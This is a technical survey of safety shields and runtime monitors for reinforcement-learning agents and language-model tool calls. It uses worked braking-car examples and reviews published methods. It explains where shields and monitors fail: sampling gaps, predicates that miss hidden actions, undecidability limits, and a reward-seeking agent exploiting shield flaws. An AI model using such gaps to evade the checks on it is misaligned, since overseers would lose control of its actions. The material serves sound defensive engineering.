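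To escape this trap, the agent in the experiments ignored the shield on 5% of its steps and picked any action at random, which gives up the guarantee during training. When the random choices were limited to those the shield allowed, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

How often the shield changes also matters. In the Antlion environment, an ant has to walk around a predator and may slip towards it. In Gravity, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs:

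| Episodes between updates | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 9.7% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

In Gravity, updating the shield less often increased both reward and danger. In Antlion, frequent updates reduced reward and increased danger, so updating a shield as soon as new data arrive is not always safer.

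A robust shield did not always produce the safest policy. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early on and flew it many times. The intervals there were therefore narrow, which made the route look safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it.

None of these shields offers the guarantee of a shield computed from a correct model, but they can start with almost no data. One option the paper suggests for future work is to begin with an optimistic shield that encourages exploration and tighten it gradually.

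### Can the approach scale to models of the wider world?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ends with open questions, including how to obtain a reliable world model and how to keep guarantees valid when the world changes. These questions also matter for advanced AI systems, which David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build around the same kind of argument. Their framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

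Work on shields supports part of this idea. A useful model doesn't have to be exact. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety and include behavior that can't really happen. Engineers can inspect its assumptions one by one, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. The robust shield also shows that a proof can account for uncertain numbers.

States missing from the model are a harder problem than uncertain numbers. Every method above that learns from data starts from a fixed list of states, and most also need to know which transitions are possible. An engineer can write such a list for a water tank, but nobody knows how to write one for a hospital or a city that leaves out nothing important, and no confidence interval covers a missing state. Making the model allow for more possibilities as a precaution soon stops helping. If the inflow to the tank could be any amount,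 no shield would exist, and the taxiing aircraft could not move once its shield had to consider every state the camera might have misread.

The other obstacle is labeling states with the facts that the specification refers to. For a general-purpose system, these would have to include facts such as whether a person has come to harm, which a program would need learned perception to determine. In the taxiing task, about a quarter of runs still failed under the interval shield, even though the model had just 16 states and described the aircraft's motion exactly.

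A designer can realistically use shielding today by limiting the task to a setting that engineers already model well, such as a single machine, and adding an alarm for readings that contradict the model and a safe way to stop. These measures protect against model errors that show up before they do damage, but not against those first revealed by an accident. Shielding broader tasks depends on whether people or AI systems can build much larger models and check them against reality. The experiments above with learned probabilities or learned perception used safety models of fewer than 5,000 states.

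## How are shields built for robots with continuous states and actions?

The shield for the hot-water tank came from a game with 602 states and two actions. A car's states and actions can't be listed this way, because its speed, its distance from an obstacle and the acceleration the agent chooses can each take any value within a range. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing a shield with minimal interference is undecidable for such systems, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Practical methods therefore block more actions than necessary, handle only certain kinds of motion, or replace part of the proof with tests.

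### A braking example

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the agent picks a new acceleration every 0.5 seconds. A shield should permit an acceleration only if the car could still stop before the obstacle by braking fully from the next decision onwards.

At speed *v*, full braking takes *v*²/10 metres. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one interval, it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be at least 54.35 metres. For any acceleration *a*, the condition is

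10 + 0.125*a* + (20 + 0.5*a*)²/10 ≤ gap

With a gap of 50 metres, the greatest permitted acceleration is 0, because the car travels 10 metres at constant speed and then needs the other 40 to stop. Every value from −5 to 0 meets the condition, so the permitted actions form an interval and the shield doesn't have to list them. If the agent requests 1.2 m/s², the shield executes the nearest permitted value, 0, a correction called projection. With a gap of 52 metres, the shield would allow up to about 0.93 m/s².

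The condition also guarantees that at least one action will be permitted at the next decision. If the car keeps its speed, it is 40 metres from the obstacle half a second later, and full braking is the only permitted action.

We can do this calculation by hand because the car moves in a straight line, the obstacle doesn't move, and braking is always the safest response. For harder systems, we need a method for finding the safe actions.

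### Dividing the state space into cells

One way to get a finite game is to divide the state space into a grid. Each cell is one state of the game and covers a range of values, such as gaps from 50 to 51 metres and speeds from 20 to 21 m/s. The agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as braking, keeping its speed or accelerating. A program works out which cells each action can lead to and then runs the usual backward computation.

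All states in a cell get the same permitted actions, so the shield permits an action only if it is safe from every state in the cell. For example, a car at 50.9 metres and 20 m/s could safely keep its speed for another half second, but the shield forbids this because a car at 50 metres and almost 21 m/s, which falls in the same cell, would need about 54.6 metres to stop if it did the same. With smaller cells, the shield forbids fewer safe actions, but halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 4 if there are two state variables and by 1,024 if there are ten.

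Determining which cells an action can lead to is also hard, because each cell contains infinitely many starting points. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell until the next decision and record the cells in which the simulations end. This sampling can miss a cell that the system could reach only from a point between the samples, so the resulting shield is supported by statistical evidence rather than a proof.

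In the main test, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing by deciding every tenth of a second whether to hit it. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high, and each bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed. With 900,000 cells and two sample points per dimension, the shield failed to prevent an unsafe run, but with four points per dimension there were no violations in a million test episodes.

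On a finer grid of 3.6 million cells, the program used sampling to compute a shield in 19 minutes, while JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state, took 41 hours. On the coarser grid, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy existed.

The researchers tested the shield with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and rarely need the shield to intervene. But a random agent may rarely encounter a flaw in the shield that a reward-seeking agent would learn to exploit, so the measured safety might not hold for other agents.

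The method also worked for a simulated car that had to follow another car closely without hitting it, while the car in front could accelerate or brake freely. A grid of about 190,000 cells was so coarse that the program classed even the starting state as unsafe. With 1.5 million cells, the program produced a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points, and tests found no unsafe run.

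Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, built the method into Uppaal, a widely used modelling tool. They also reduced the size of the finished shield, which matters if it has to fit on a small onboard computer. For the bouncing ball, the tool took 218 seconds to compute a shield with 1.43 million cells. Another program then merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 rectangular regions, without changing any of the shield's decisions.

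A better choice of coordinates helped even more. The researchers replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. A grid of 1,300 cells was then enough, and the tool computed the shield in 5 seconds. For the braking car, one could similarly replace the gap with the gap minus the braking distance, so that the edge of the safe region becomes a straight line along the grid.

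### Temporal-logic rules with numbers

Standard LTL is built from facts that are either true or false, so a designer who wants a rule about speeds or distances first has to divide the numbers into ranges by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, compute shields for an extension of LTL in which the basic facts can be comparisons between numbers. In their running example, the environment picks a whole number *x* at each step and the agent answers with a whole number *y*. There are two rules:

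G ((*x* < 10) → X (*y* > 9))

G ((*x* ≥ 10) → (*y* ≤ *x*))

Suppose *x* is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. At the later step, the first rule requires *y* to be more than 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield must replace it with 10, the only value left.

To compute the shield, a program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and works out which combinations are possible. For instance, if *x* is 7, then *y* cannot be both greater than 9 and at most *x*. The result is an ordinary LTL formula that existing tools can solve as a finite game. At runtime, the shield converts the actual numbers into true-or-false values and checks them against the winning region. If the agent's choice is unsafe, the shield finds a safe replacement with an SMT solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying logical constraints. The solver can also look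 for the safe value closest to the agent's choice, which amounts to projection.

The method requires a type of arithmetic in which a program can always decide whether there are values that satisfy a condition for all values of some other variables. Linear arithmetic on integers or real numbers meets this requirement. On 13 specifications from earlier work, the method took 0.16 milliseconds on average to find a replacement value, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the earlier method.

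However, each comparison in this logic uses only numbers from a single time step. A designer could write the braking condition as a rule, and the solver would find the nearest permitted acceleration. But the game lets the environment choose any next gap and speed, so solving it cannot show that a car that obeys the rule now will still be able to obey it half a second later. Showing that requires a separate argument about how the car moves.

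### Reachable sets and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield based on reachability analysis. The shield needs a differential equation for the robot's motion, bounds on disturbances and measurement errors, and the regions to avoid. At each decision, it computes every state the robot could reach in the near future under any possible control input. If this set overlaps one of the regions to avoid, the shield rules out the inputs that cause the overlap. It then picks the remaining input closest to the one the agent chose.

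To trace an overlap back to the inputs, the shield needs a suitable description of the reachable set. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which describe each point in a set by a polynomial whose variables range from −1 to 1. For the braking car, we can write the acceleration as −1.5 + 3.5α, which covers the range from −5 to 2. If disturbances can shift the car by up to 0.1 metres, the distance it travels in the next half second is

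9.8125 + 0.4375α + 0.1β

The shield can choose α but not β, so it accepts a value of α only if the car avoids the obstacle for every possible β. In more complex systems, variables like β also represent measurement errors and approximations in the calculation.

If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not go through it, the safe inputs form separate regions. The shield then has to solve a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which includes yes-or-no choices as well as continuous numbers. Such problems are NP-hard in general, but simplified versions were fast enough in these tests:

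| System | State variables | Average time to solve the optimisation | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car, half a metre long | 5 | 0.14 s | hit an obstacle | reached the goal |
| Car in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios | 4 | 0.043 s | 10 collisions | no collisions |
| Simulated drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.004 s | left the permitted area | stayed inside |

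The racing car ran the shield on its own processor and detected obstacles with a laser scanner. Its agent had trained without a shield on maps similar but not identical to the test course. The test shows that the method can run on real hardware, but comparing driven routes on one course cannot give a failure rate.

The traffic scenarios provide more data, although the unshielded agent already avoided collisions in 99.5% of them. The agent reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios with the shield and 1,907 without it, so the shield did not make it overcautious. The shield's guarantee applies only when other road users obey traffic rules.

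The basic guarantee also ends at the planning horizon, which was only 0.8 seconds in the traffic scenarios. In the braking example, the car covers less than 17 metres in that time even if it accelerates, so a shield that checked only the next 0.8 seconds would let it accelerate with a gap of 50 metres. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either requiring every plan to end with the robot safely at rest or having a separate emergency planner take over when the shield finds no safe plan.

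### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function *h* of the state that is at least zero in a safe region and negative outside it. The shield limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. A common form of the condition is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −κ*h*

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* reaches zero, the condition no longer lets it fall, so the system stays in the safe region.

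For the braking car, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance:

*h* = gap − *v*²/10

The rate of change of *h* is −*v*(1 + *a*/5). At 50 metres and 20 m/s, *h* is 10. With κ = 1, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while with κ = 2 it may have any acceleration up to 0. The condition is quick to check because it is linear in *a*.

The barrier function has to account for braking distance as well as the gap, because a moving car cannot stop instantly when the gap reaches zero. Finding a suitable function is much harder for robots with complex motion, and Kochdumper and colleagues list this as a main drawback, particularly when obstacles move. They add that barrier functions often exclude many safe states and that disturbances and limits on the control inputs are difficult to account for. In a static environment, however, the safety guarantee has no time limit.

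Könighofer and colleagues discuss a method that computes barrier functions automatically but allows only affine ones, in which each state variable appears as a linear term. Affine functions are easy to compute but overly cautious. If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, the least restrictive valid affine function is the gap minus 4*v*, which requires a gap of 80 metres at top speed, twice the actual braking distance.

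### Backup controllers and theorem proving

The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, combines an unverified controller with a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe within a certain region. A switch lets the unverified controller act as long as the system will still be in that region at the next decision, and otherwise hands control to the backup. The designer has to know the backup's safe region and how far the system can move between decisions, but doesn't have to compute the full set of safe actions.

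For the car, the backup could be full braking. If the agent selects an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² when the gap is 50 metres, a Simplex switch brakes at 5 m/s², whereas projection would only reduce the acceleration to 0. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that such large corrections can prevent the agent from completing its task.

Theorem proving can show that a whole range of actions is safe instead of just one backup. Let *T* be the time between decisions and *B* the strongest braking. As long as the car is still moving at the end of the interval, the general form of the braking condition is

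*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ gap

An engineer can use a theorem prover to show, for all values of these symbols, that a car that obeys the condition never hits the obstacle. This requires no grid, and the same proof covers a truck with weaker brakes. However, someone usually has to come up with the condition first, and the prover may need human guidance.

Fulton and Platzer's method, justified speculative control, combines such a proof with a runtime check that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions. Once the two disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try actions that were not proven safe, including potentially unsafe ones. The learning process can then use the distance between the observed behaviour and the model to guide the agent back to situations that the proof covers. Könighofer and colleagues note that this makes unsafe behaviour less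 likely in partly unknown environments, but it does not guarantee safety.

### Running the shield only where the network may fail

A shield that calls a solver before every action can slow an agent considerably. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this slowdown in Particle World, a simulation where an agent must move through a small arena without hitting walls or obstacles. The agent's neural network has eight inputs: the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions and the positions of the agent and its target.

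The researchers trained more than 250 agents and selected the best five. None collided in 100 random trials, but a program that checks neural networks found inputs that would lead each of them to make an unsafe move. In another test, these agents had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6%, which the shield reduced to zero. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of their actions, but checking every action made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

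The remedy was to identify in advance the inputs for which the network doesn't need a shield. A fast sampling method first divides the input space into regions that seem safe or unsafe. A verification program then tries to prove that the network makes no unsafe move in the regions that seem safe, and reclassifies any region where it finds a counterexample. This left about 60,000 potentially unsafe regions on average. Another program merges these into larger regions so that the agent can quickly check whether its current input lies in one of them. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.

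The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the agents were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. Verifying each agent beforehand took roughly two hours on a computing cluster. In a more realistic robot simulation, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The researchers skipped formal verification there to save time, so the guarantee was only probabilistic. The robot also had only seven distance readings, 30 degrees apart, and could miss an obstacle between them.

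Unlike an ordinary shield, this one is tied to a particular agent, because the proof applies only to one network and any further training would invalidate it. The safety rule in Particle World was also unusually simple. The agent has no momentum, so it only has to avoid stepping farther than the distance to the nearest obstacle in the direction of the step. For a car, the verified rule would have to include the braking distance.

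### Adapting to obstacles found along the way

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety rule keeps changing. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated robot whose state consists of its two position coordinates and its heading. The shield detects obstacles only within a square around the robot. On the paper's coarsest grid, this square has 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle, so covering every possible layout would require computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

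The researchers instead compute one shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell were the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, a program combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions they all permit. Some states may then have no permitted action, for example because the robot would have to turn left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid another. The program marks such states as unsafe and repeats the backward computation until every remaining state has a permitted action.

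Obstacles may also lie just outside the square. The shield therefore treats everything beyond the edge as unsafe and permits an action only if the robot can then stay inside the square forever. After each move, the program tries to compute a new shield for the robot's current surroundings. If the new shield permits no action from the robot's position, the old one stays in use. The old shield remains valid under the proof's assumption that obstacles don't move.

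Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. While the robot was moving, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing the shield from scratch. In the model, the robot makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would come too late for a real robot moving at that pace. The shielded robot never collided, but it sometimes got stuck.

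### Motion between decisions, delays and model errors

A real robot keeps moving between decisions. Kochdumper and colleagues account for this by computing reachable sets for whole time intervals, which also covers collisions partway through a step. The grid method of Corsi, Mallik and colleagues defines safety only at the time steps. Their robot can move 4 centimetres between steps, and the guarantee does not rule out hitting a corner on the way. A modeller can fix this by making failure permanent in the model, so that a collision between two steps is still recorded at the next one.

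The problem also affects barrier functions if the shield checks the condition only at each decision. With κ = 4, the condition allows the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 50 metres away. This is safe if the shield can correct the acceleration continuously, but if the car has to keep accelerating for half a second, it ends up 39.75 metres from the obstacle at 21 m/s and needs 44.1 metres to stop. The designer has to choose a smaller κ or include the time between decisions in the condition.

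Delays have a similar effect. If commands take 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes, a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 metres before it responds. A shield can allow for this by predicting where the car will be when the command takes effect and starting its calculation there. If the car is holding its speed with a gap of 50 metres, the shield must then order it to brake at about 1.9 m/s² or more, whereas without the delay it could have kept its speed. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend the same approach for the shield's own computation time. They set a fixed time for the computation, predict every state the robot could reach by the end of it, and fall back on the previous safe plan or an emergency manoeuvre if the computation overruns.

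Errors in the model are harder to handle. For the racing car, Kochdumper and colleagues recorded data from real drives and chose bounds on disturbances and measurement errors wide enough to explain the data. The guarantee holds as long as later conditions stay within those bounds.

Suppose the braking car is on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. The shield still lets it keep its speed for half a second, then orders full braking at 40 metres. Half a second later, the car is going 18 m/s instead of the expected 17.5 m/s. A runtime check can detect this difference, but the car needed 50 metres to stop on the wet road, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

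## Does a shield need a list of possible actions?

The shields for the water tank and the grid worlds went through a finite list of actions and removed the unsafe ones. Such a list is enough, but a shield can work without one. The braking car's shield uses a single inequality to permit infinitely many accelerations. With or without a list, any shield must decide whether to allow a proposed action, bound what the action can lead to, and find a safe fallback action to substitute for an unsafe one.

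### What a finite list makes easy

With a finite list of actions, a program can look up each action's possible consequences, whether to allow it, and what to use as a fallback. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the transition function Δ gives the possible consequences of each action, and the winning region determines which actions to allow. To find a fallback, the shield tries the other actions until one leads back into that region, and at least one always does. A post-shield can also store one fixed substitute for each situation in advance.

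If a robot has four moves and its model has 10,000 abstract states, there are only 40,000 state-action pairs to check. When actions are text, there are too many to list. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an action is a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible actions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10⁸⁵ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to list. For example, there are about 140 trillion different commands that delete a file whose name is ten lowercase letters.

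A post-shield that only judges one proposed action doesn't need a list of the others. Planning and finding a fallback are harder, because the backward computation used in planning has to take all actions into account and the search for a fallback may have to go through many of them.

### Grouping actions by predicates

The solution is to treat many actions as one. The designer chooses *k* predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "does this command delete something?" and "is its path inside the project folder?" Actions with the same answers to all the tests form a class, so there are at most 2ᵏ classes, however many actions exist. The two predicates above sort all possible file commands into four classes, so a model with 10,000 abstract states again has 40,000 state-class pairs to check.

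Computer security researchers used this idea long before shields existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an automaton for the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Each transition carries a predicate, such as "this step is not a send", so the automaton can handle infinitely many steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) groups the tool calls of language models in the same way.

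Grouping loses nothing if neither the specification nor the model needs to tell the members of a class apart. This means that any two actions *a* and *b* in the same class must satisfy

Δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) = Δ(*g*, *l*, *b*)

for every game state *g* and label *l*. The shield's decision depends only on the next game state, so it will then make the same decisions as a shield with a complete list.

Suppose the designer adds a rule against deleting the project's logbook. The class of deletions inside the project folder then contains one forbidden command among many harmless ones. If the model describes the class by a typical member, the shield lets the agent delete the logbook. If the model describes it by the worst member, the shield is correct but blocks every deletion in the folder. Grouping continuous states into grid cells involves the same compromise. In this example, a third predicate, "does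 the path name the logbook?", separates the forbidden command from the harmless ones.

Each new predicate can double the number of classes, so 20 predicates can produce about a million. The number is usually smaller because some combinations are impossible. For example, a path cannot both point to the logbook and lie outside the project folder.

Some rules can't be enforced with a fixed set of predicates. To enforce "never delete a file before backing it up", the shield has to track which files the agent has backed up. Ten files give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and if the number of files is unlimited, so is the number of states. A monitor can still check each deletion against a growing list of backed-up files. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, although he expects real security rules to need only modest memory. But the backward computation needs a finite game, so planning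 ahead requires further simplification.

The predicates must also recognise every action they are meant to cover. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the automaton enforces the intended rule only if its "send" predicate covers them all.

Finally, to fall back on a safe class, the shield must still find a particular action in it, and the class might be empty. For numerical actions, an SMT solver or projection can find a suitable value. For file commands, the designer can store a known example from each safe class, such as the command that lists the contents of the project folder.

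### When the action is a program

A predicate is useful only if the shield can evaluate it before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent submits a script that reads a folder name from a settings file, adds "/cache" to the name and deletes the resulting folder. The script is harmless if the settings file names the project folder, but it may delete someone else's data if the file names another folder. The shield can't tell these cases apart from the script's text alone, because the text is the same in both. It could also read the settings file, but another script might get the name from a website or from a computation that takes hours to work out.

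This difficulty has no general solution. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. It states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) relates security rules to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. One of its examples is the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Given any program *P*, one could write a new program that first simulates *P*, without letting it touch the real disk, and then writes to the boot sector. The new program breaks the rule exactly if *P* halts. A checker that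 could decide for every program whether it obeys the rule could therefore be used to decide whether *P* halts, which Turing proved to be impossible in general.

So a checker that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong. If it is sound, meaning it never accepts a harmful program, it must reject some harmless ones. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that a program must eventually halt. A checker can enforce the rule by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps. It can identify these by simulation, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so there are only finitely many inputs to try. But it also rejects every program that halts after 101 steps.

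Useful checkers are still possible despite Rice's theorem, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs. A script that deletes one folder by its full name is easy to check. A script that reads the folder's path from a settings file is harder, and a sound checker that cannot determine the path has to reject the script, even if the setting is correct.

### Checking before or during the run

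Checking each operation just before it runs is easier. When the script is about to delete a folder, the path is a particular string, and a program can test whether it lies inside the project folder. Grouping then works again, because the shield applies its predicates to each operation instead of the whole script.

Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways to enforce a rule on a program. A static analysis accepts or rejects the program before it runs. An execution monitor runs alongside the program and intervenes when the program is about to break the rule. A program rewriter changes the program in advance so that it can't break the rule, for example by inserting a test before every deletion. The table shows which rules each mechanism can enforce without interfering with programs that already obey them:

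| Rule for the program | Static analysis | Execution monitor | Program rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halts within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| It halts on at least one input | no | no | no |

The monitor can't enforce the secret-file rule because doing so requires comparing what the program does with what it would have done without the file. A rewriter can avoid this comparison by changing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. This doesn't change how a program behaves if it would have ignored the file.

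Monitors also usually slow the program down, and they may detect a problem only after the program has done part of its work. A static analysis finds the problem before the program runs.

Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor whose only power is to stop the program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot know how the run will continue, so it must stop the program as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if later steps might have corrected the violation. It must also do so after finitely many steps, so every violation must show in a finite beginning of the run. Together, these conditions describe a safety property.

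This excludes some important security rules. For example, whether a program leaks a password depends on whether it would have behaved differently with another password, which a single run cannot show. "No user waits forever" is also excluded, because it is a liveness property.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

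A monitor can protect the boot sector without a model of the world, because the forbidden event is an operation the monitor can block. A car crash results from other actions, so a monitor cannot block it directly. Könighofer and colleagues note that traditional enforcement, which is based only on the events so far, may act too late for a learning agent.

The same problem can arise in software. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service gives the resource to another program. If the first program uses the resource again, a monitor can detect the violation but can no longer prevent the conflict. To prevent it, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program would ever use the resource again, which is as hard as deciding whether a program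 halts.

### Holding actions back

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the series is complete and obeys the rule, the monitor executes all of it.

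Databases use a similar technique for transactions, which are groups of changes that should take effect together or not at all. A transaction breaks this rule until it is finished, so a monitor that can only stop the program would have to intervene at the first step, whereas an edit automaton can wait until the last step.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can check the property on any finite run and that doing nothing satisfies it. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly if infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor can then suppress actions and release them each time the run so far, including those actions, satisfies the property. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything.

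It does not include the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program might open resources 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on forever. The run is valid because the program eventually closes every resource, but at least one resource is always open after the first step. The monitor would therefore never reach a point where it could release the actions.

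Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, set two requirements for an enforcement monitor. Soundness means that the resulting run obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor changes the program's behaviour as little as possible, much like minimal interference for shields. According to the paper, monitors that can store actions and release them later can enforce nothing beyond response properties, for which every valid infinite run has infinitely many valid beginnings. They cannot enforce a rule such as "from some point on, the alarm stays off". If the alarm keeps going on and off forever, the run breaks the rule, but it looks acceptable whenever the alarm is off. A monitor that released the stored actions at those moments would eventually release the entire run.

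A shield can rarely hold actions back, because a reinforcement learning agent needs the environment's response before it can choose its next action. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same limitation for email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the program should have sent it. Similarly, a drone would keep flying if a shield held back its steering commands.

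### Is doing nothing a safe fallback?

Stopping is always a safe fallback if nothing happens after the stop. If a run satisfies a safety property, every beginning of that run does too, so cutting it short cannot violate the property. But the environment may keep changing after the agent stops. If the agent controlling the water tank stops while the valve is open, the tank may overflow.

A software system usually stays as it is when an agent stops acting, but stopping can also be harmful. Suppose an agent transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another. After the withdrawal, the bank flags the receiving account, so the shield blocks the deposit. Doing nothing would have been safe before the withdrawal, but now it leaves the customer without the money.

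Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a seller who has received a payment may take no action except providing the service. A monitor can block every other action, but it cannot prevent the seller from stopping. Hamlen and colleagues point out more generally that a monitor cannot enforce a rule if every intervention it can make would break that rule. For example, a monitor that can only terminate a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must complete some step before it terminates.

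A shield can deal with the bank transfer if the specification includes the obligation to finish it. One such rule is

G (withdraw → X (deposit ∨ refund))

which requires a deposit or a refund immediately after every withdrawal. If the model allows the bank to refuse a deposit but not a refund, the state after a withdrawal is safe, and the fallback there is a refund. If the bank can refuse both, the backward computation marks this state as dangerous, and the shield blocks the withdrawal. The shield thus makes sure that a fallback exists before the agent starts the transfer. A designer can also avoid the problem by replacing the two actions with a single "transfer" action that the bank either completes or rejects as a whole.

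No single fallback suits every rule, so Xiao and colleagues let the designer choose for each rule whether to block the call, redirect it to a safe alternative or refer it to a person. Waiting for a person's answer also means doing nothing, so the designer has to check that the system will stay safe in the meantime.

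## Can the tool calls of a language model be checked like the actions of a robot?

A program can check a language model's tool calls much as a shield checks a robot's actions, because every call passes through one point before it takes effect. However, most such programs have no model of how the tools will respond, so they are closer to monitors than to shields. They can reliably stop a call that breaks a written rule but may allow one that later leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish its task.

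### The tool-call interface

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are ordinary functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", along with the names and types of their arguments. The model uses a tool by writing a structured request, for example

refund(order: "W100", amount: 30)

A separate program, the runtime, recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a reply to the user. A language model working in this loop is an agent, and the tools and the data behind them are its environment.

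*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking an agent's tool calls. All of the agent's external effects go through them, and a call has a fixed structure, unlike the free text in which the model reasons. There are finitely many tool names, so a rule can name the refund tool without covering every way of asking for a refund. The possible arguments are unlimited, but a rule can group them with predicates such as "the amount is at most 42".

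In some ways, tool calls are easier to check than a robot's movements. A drone keeps flying while its shield computes, but a refund requested by a language model does not happen until the runtime executes the call. A robot also has to estimate its distance from a wall, whereas a program can read the amount of a refund directly from the request. These advantages shrink if a tool accepts a whole program as its argument, and they disappear if the harm is in the model's reply to the user.

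### Rules for individual calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for language model agents. Each rule has three main parts: an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

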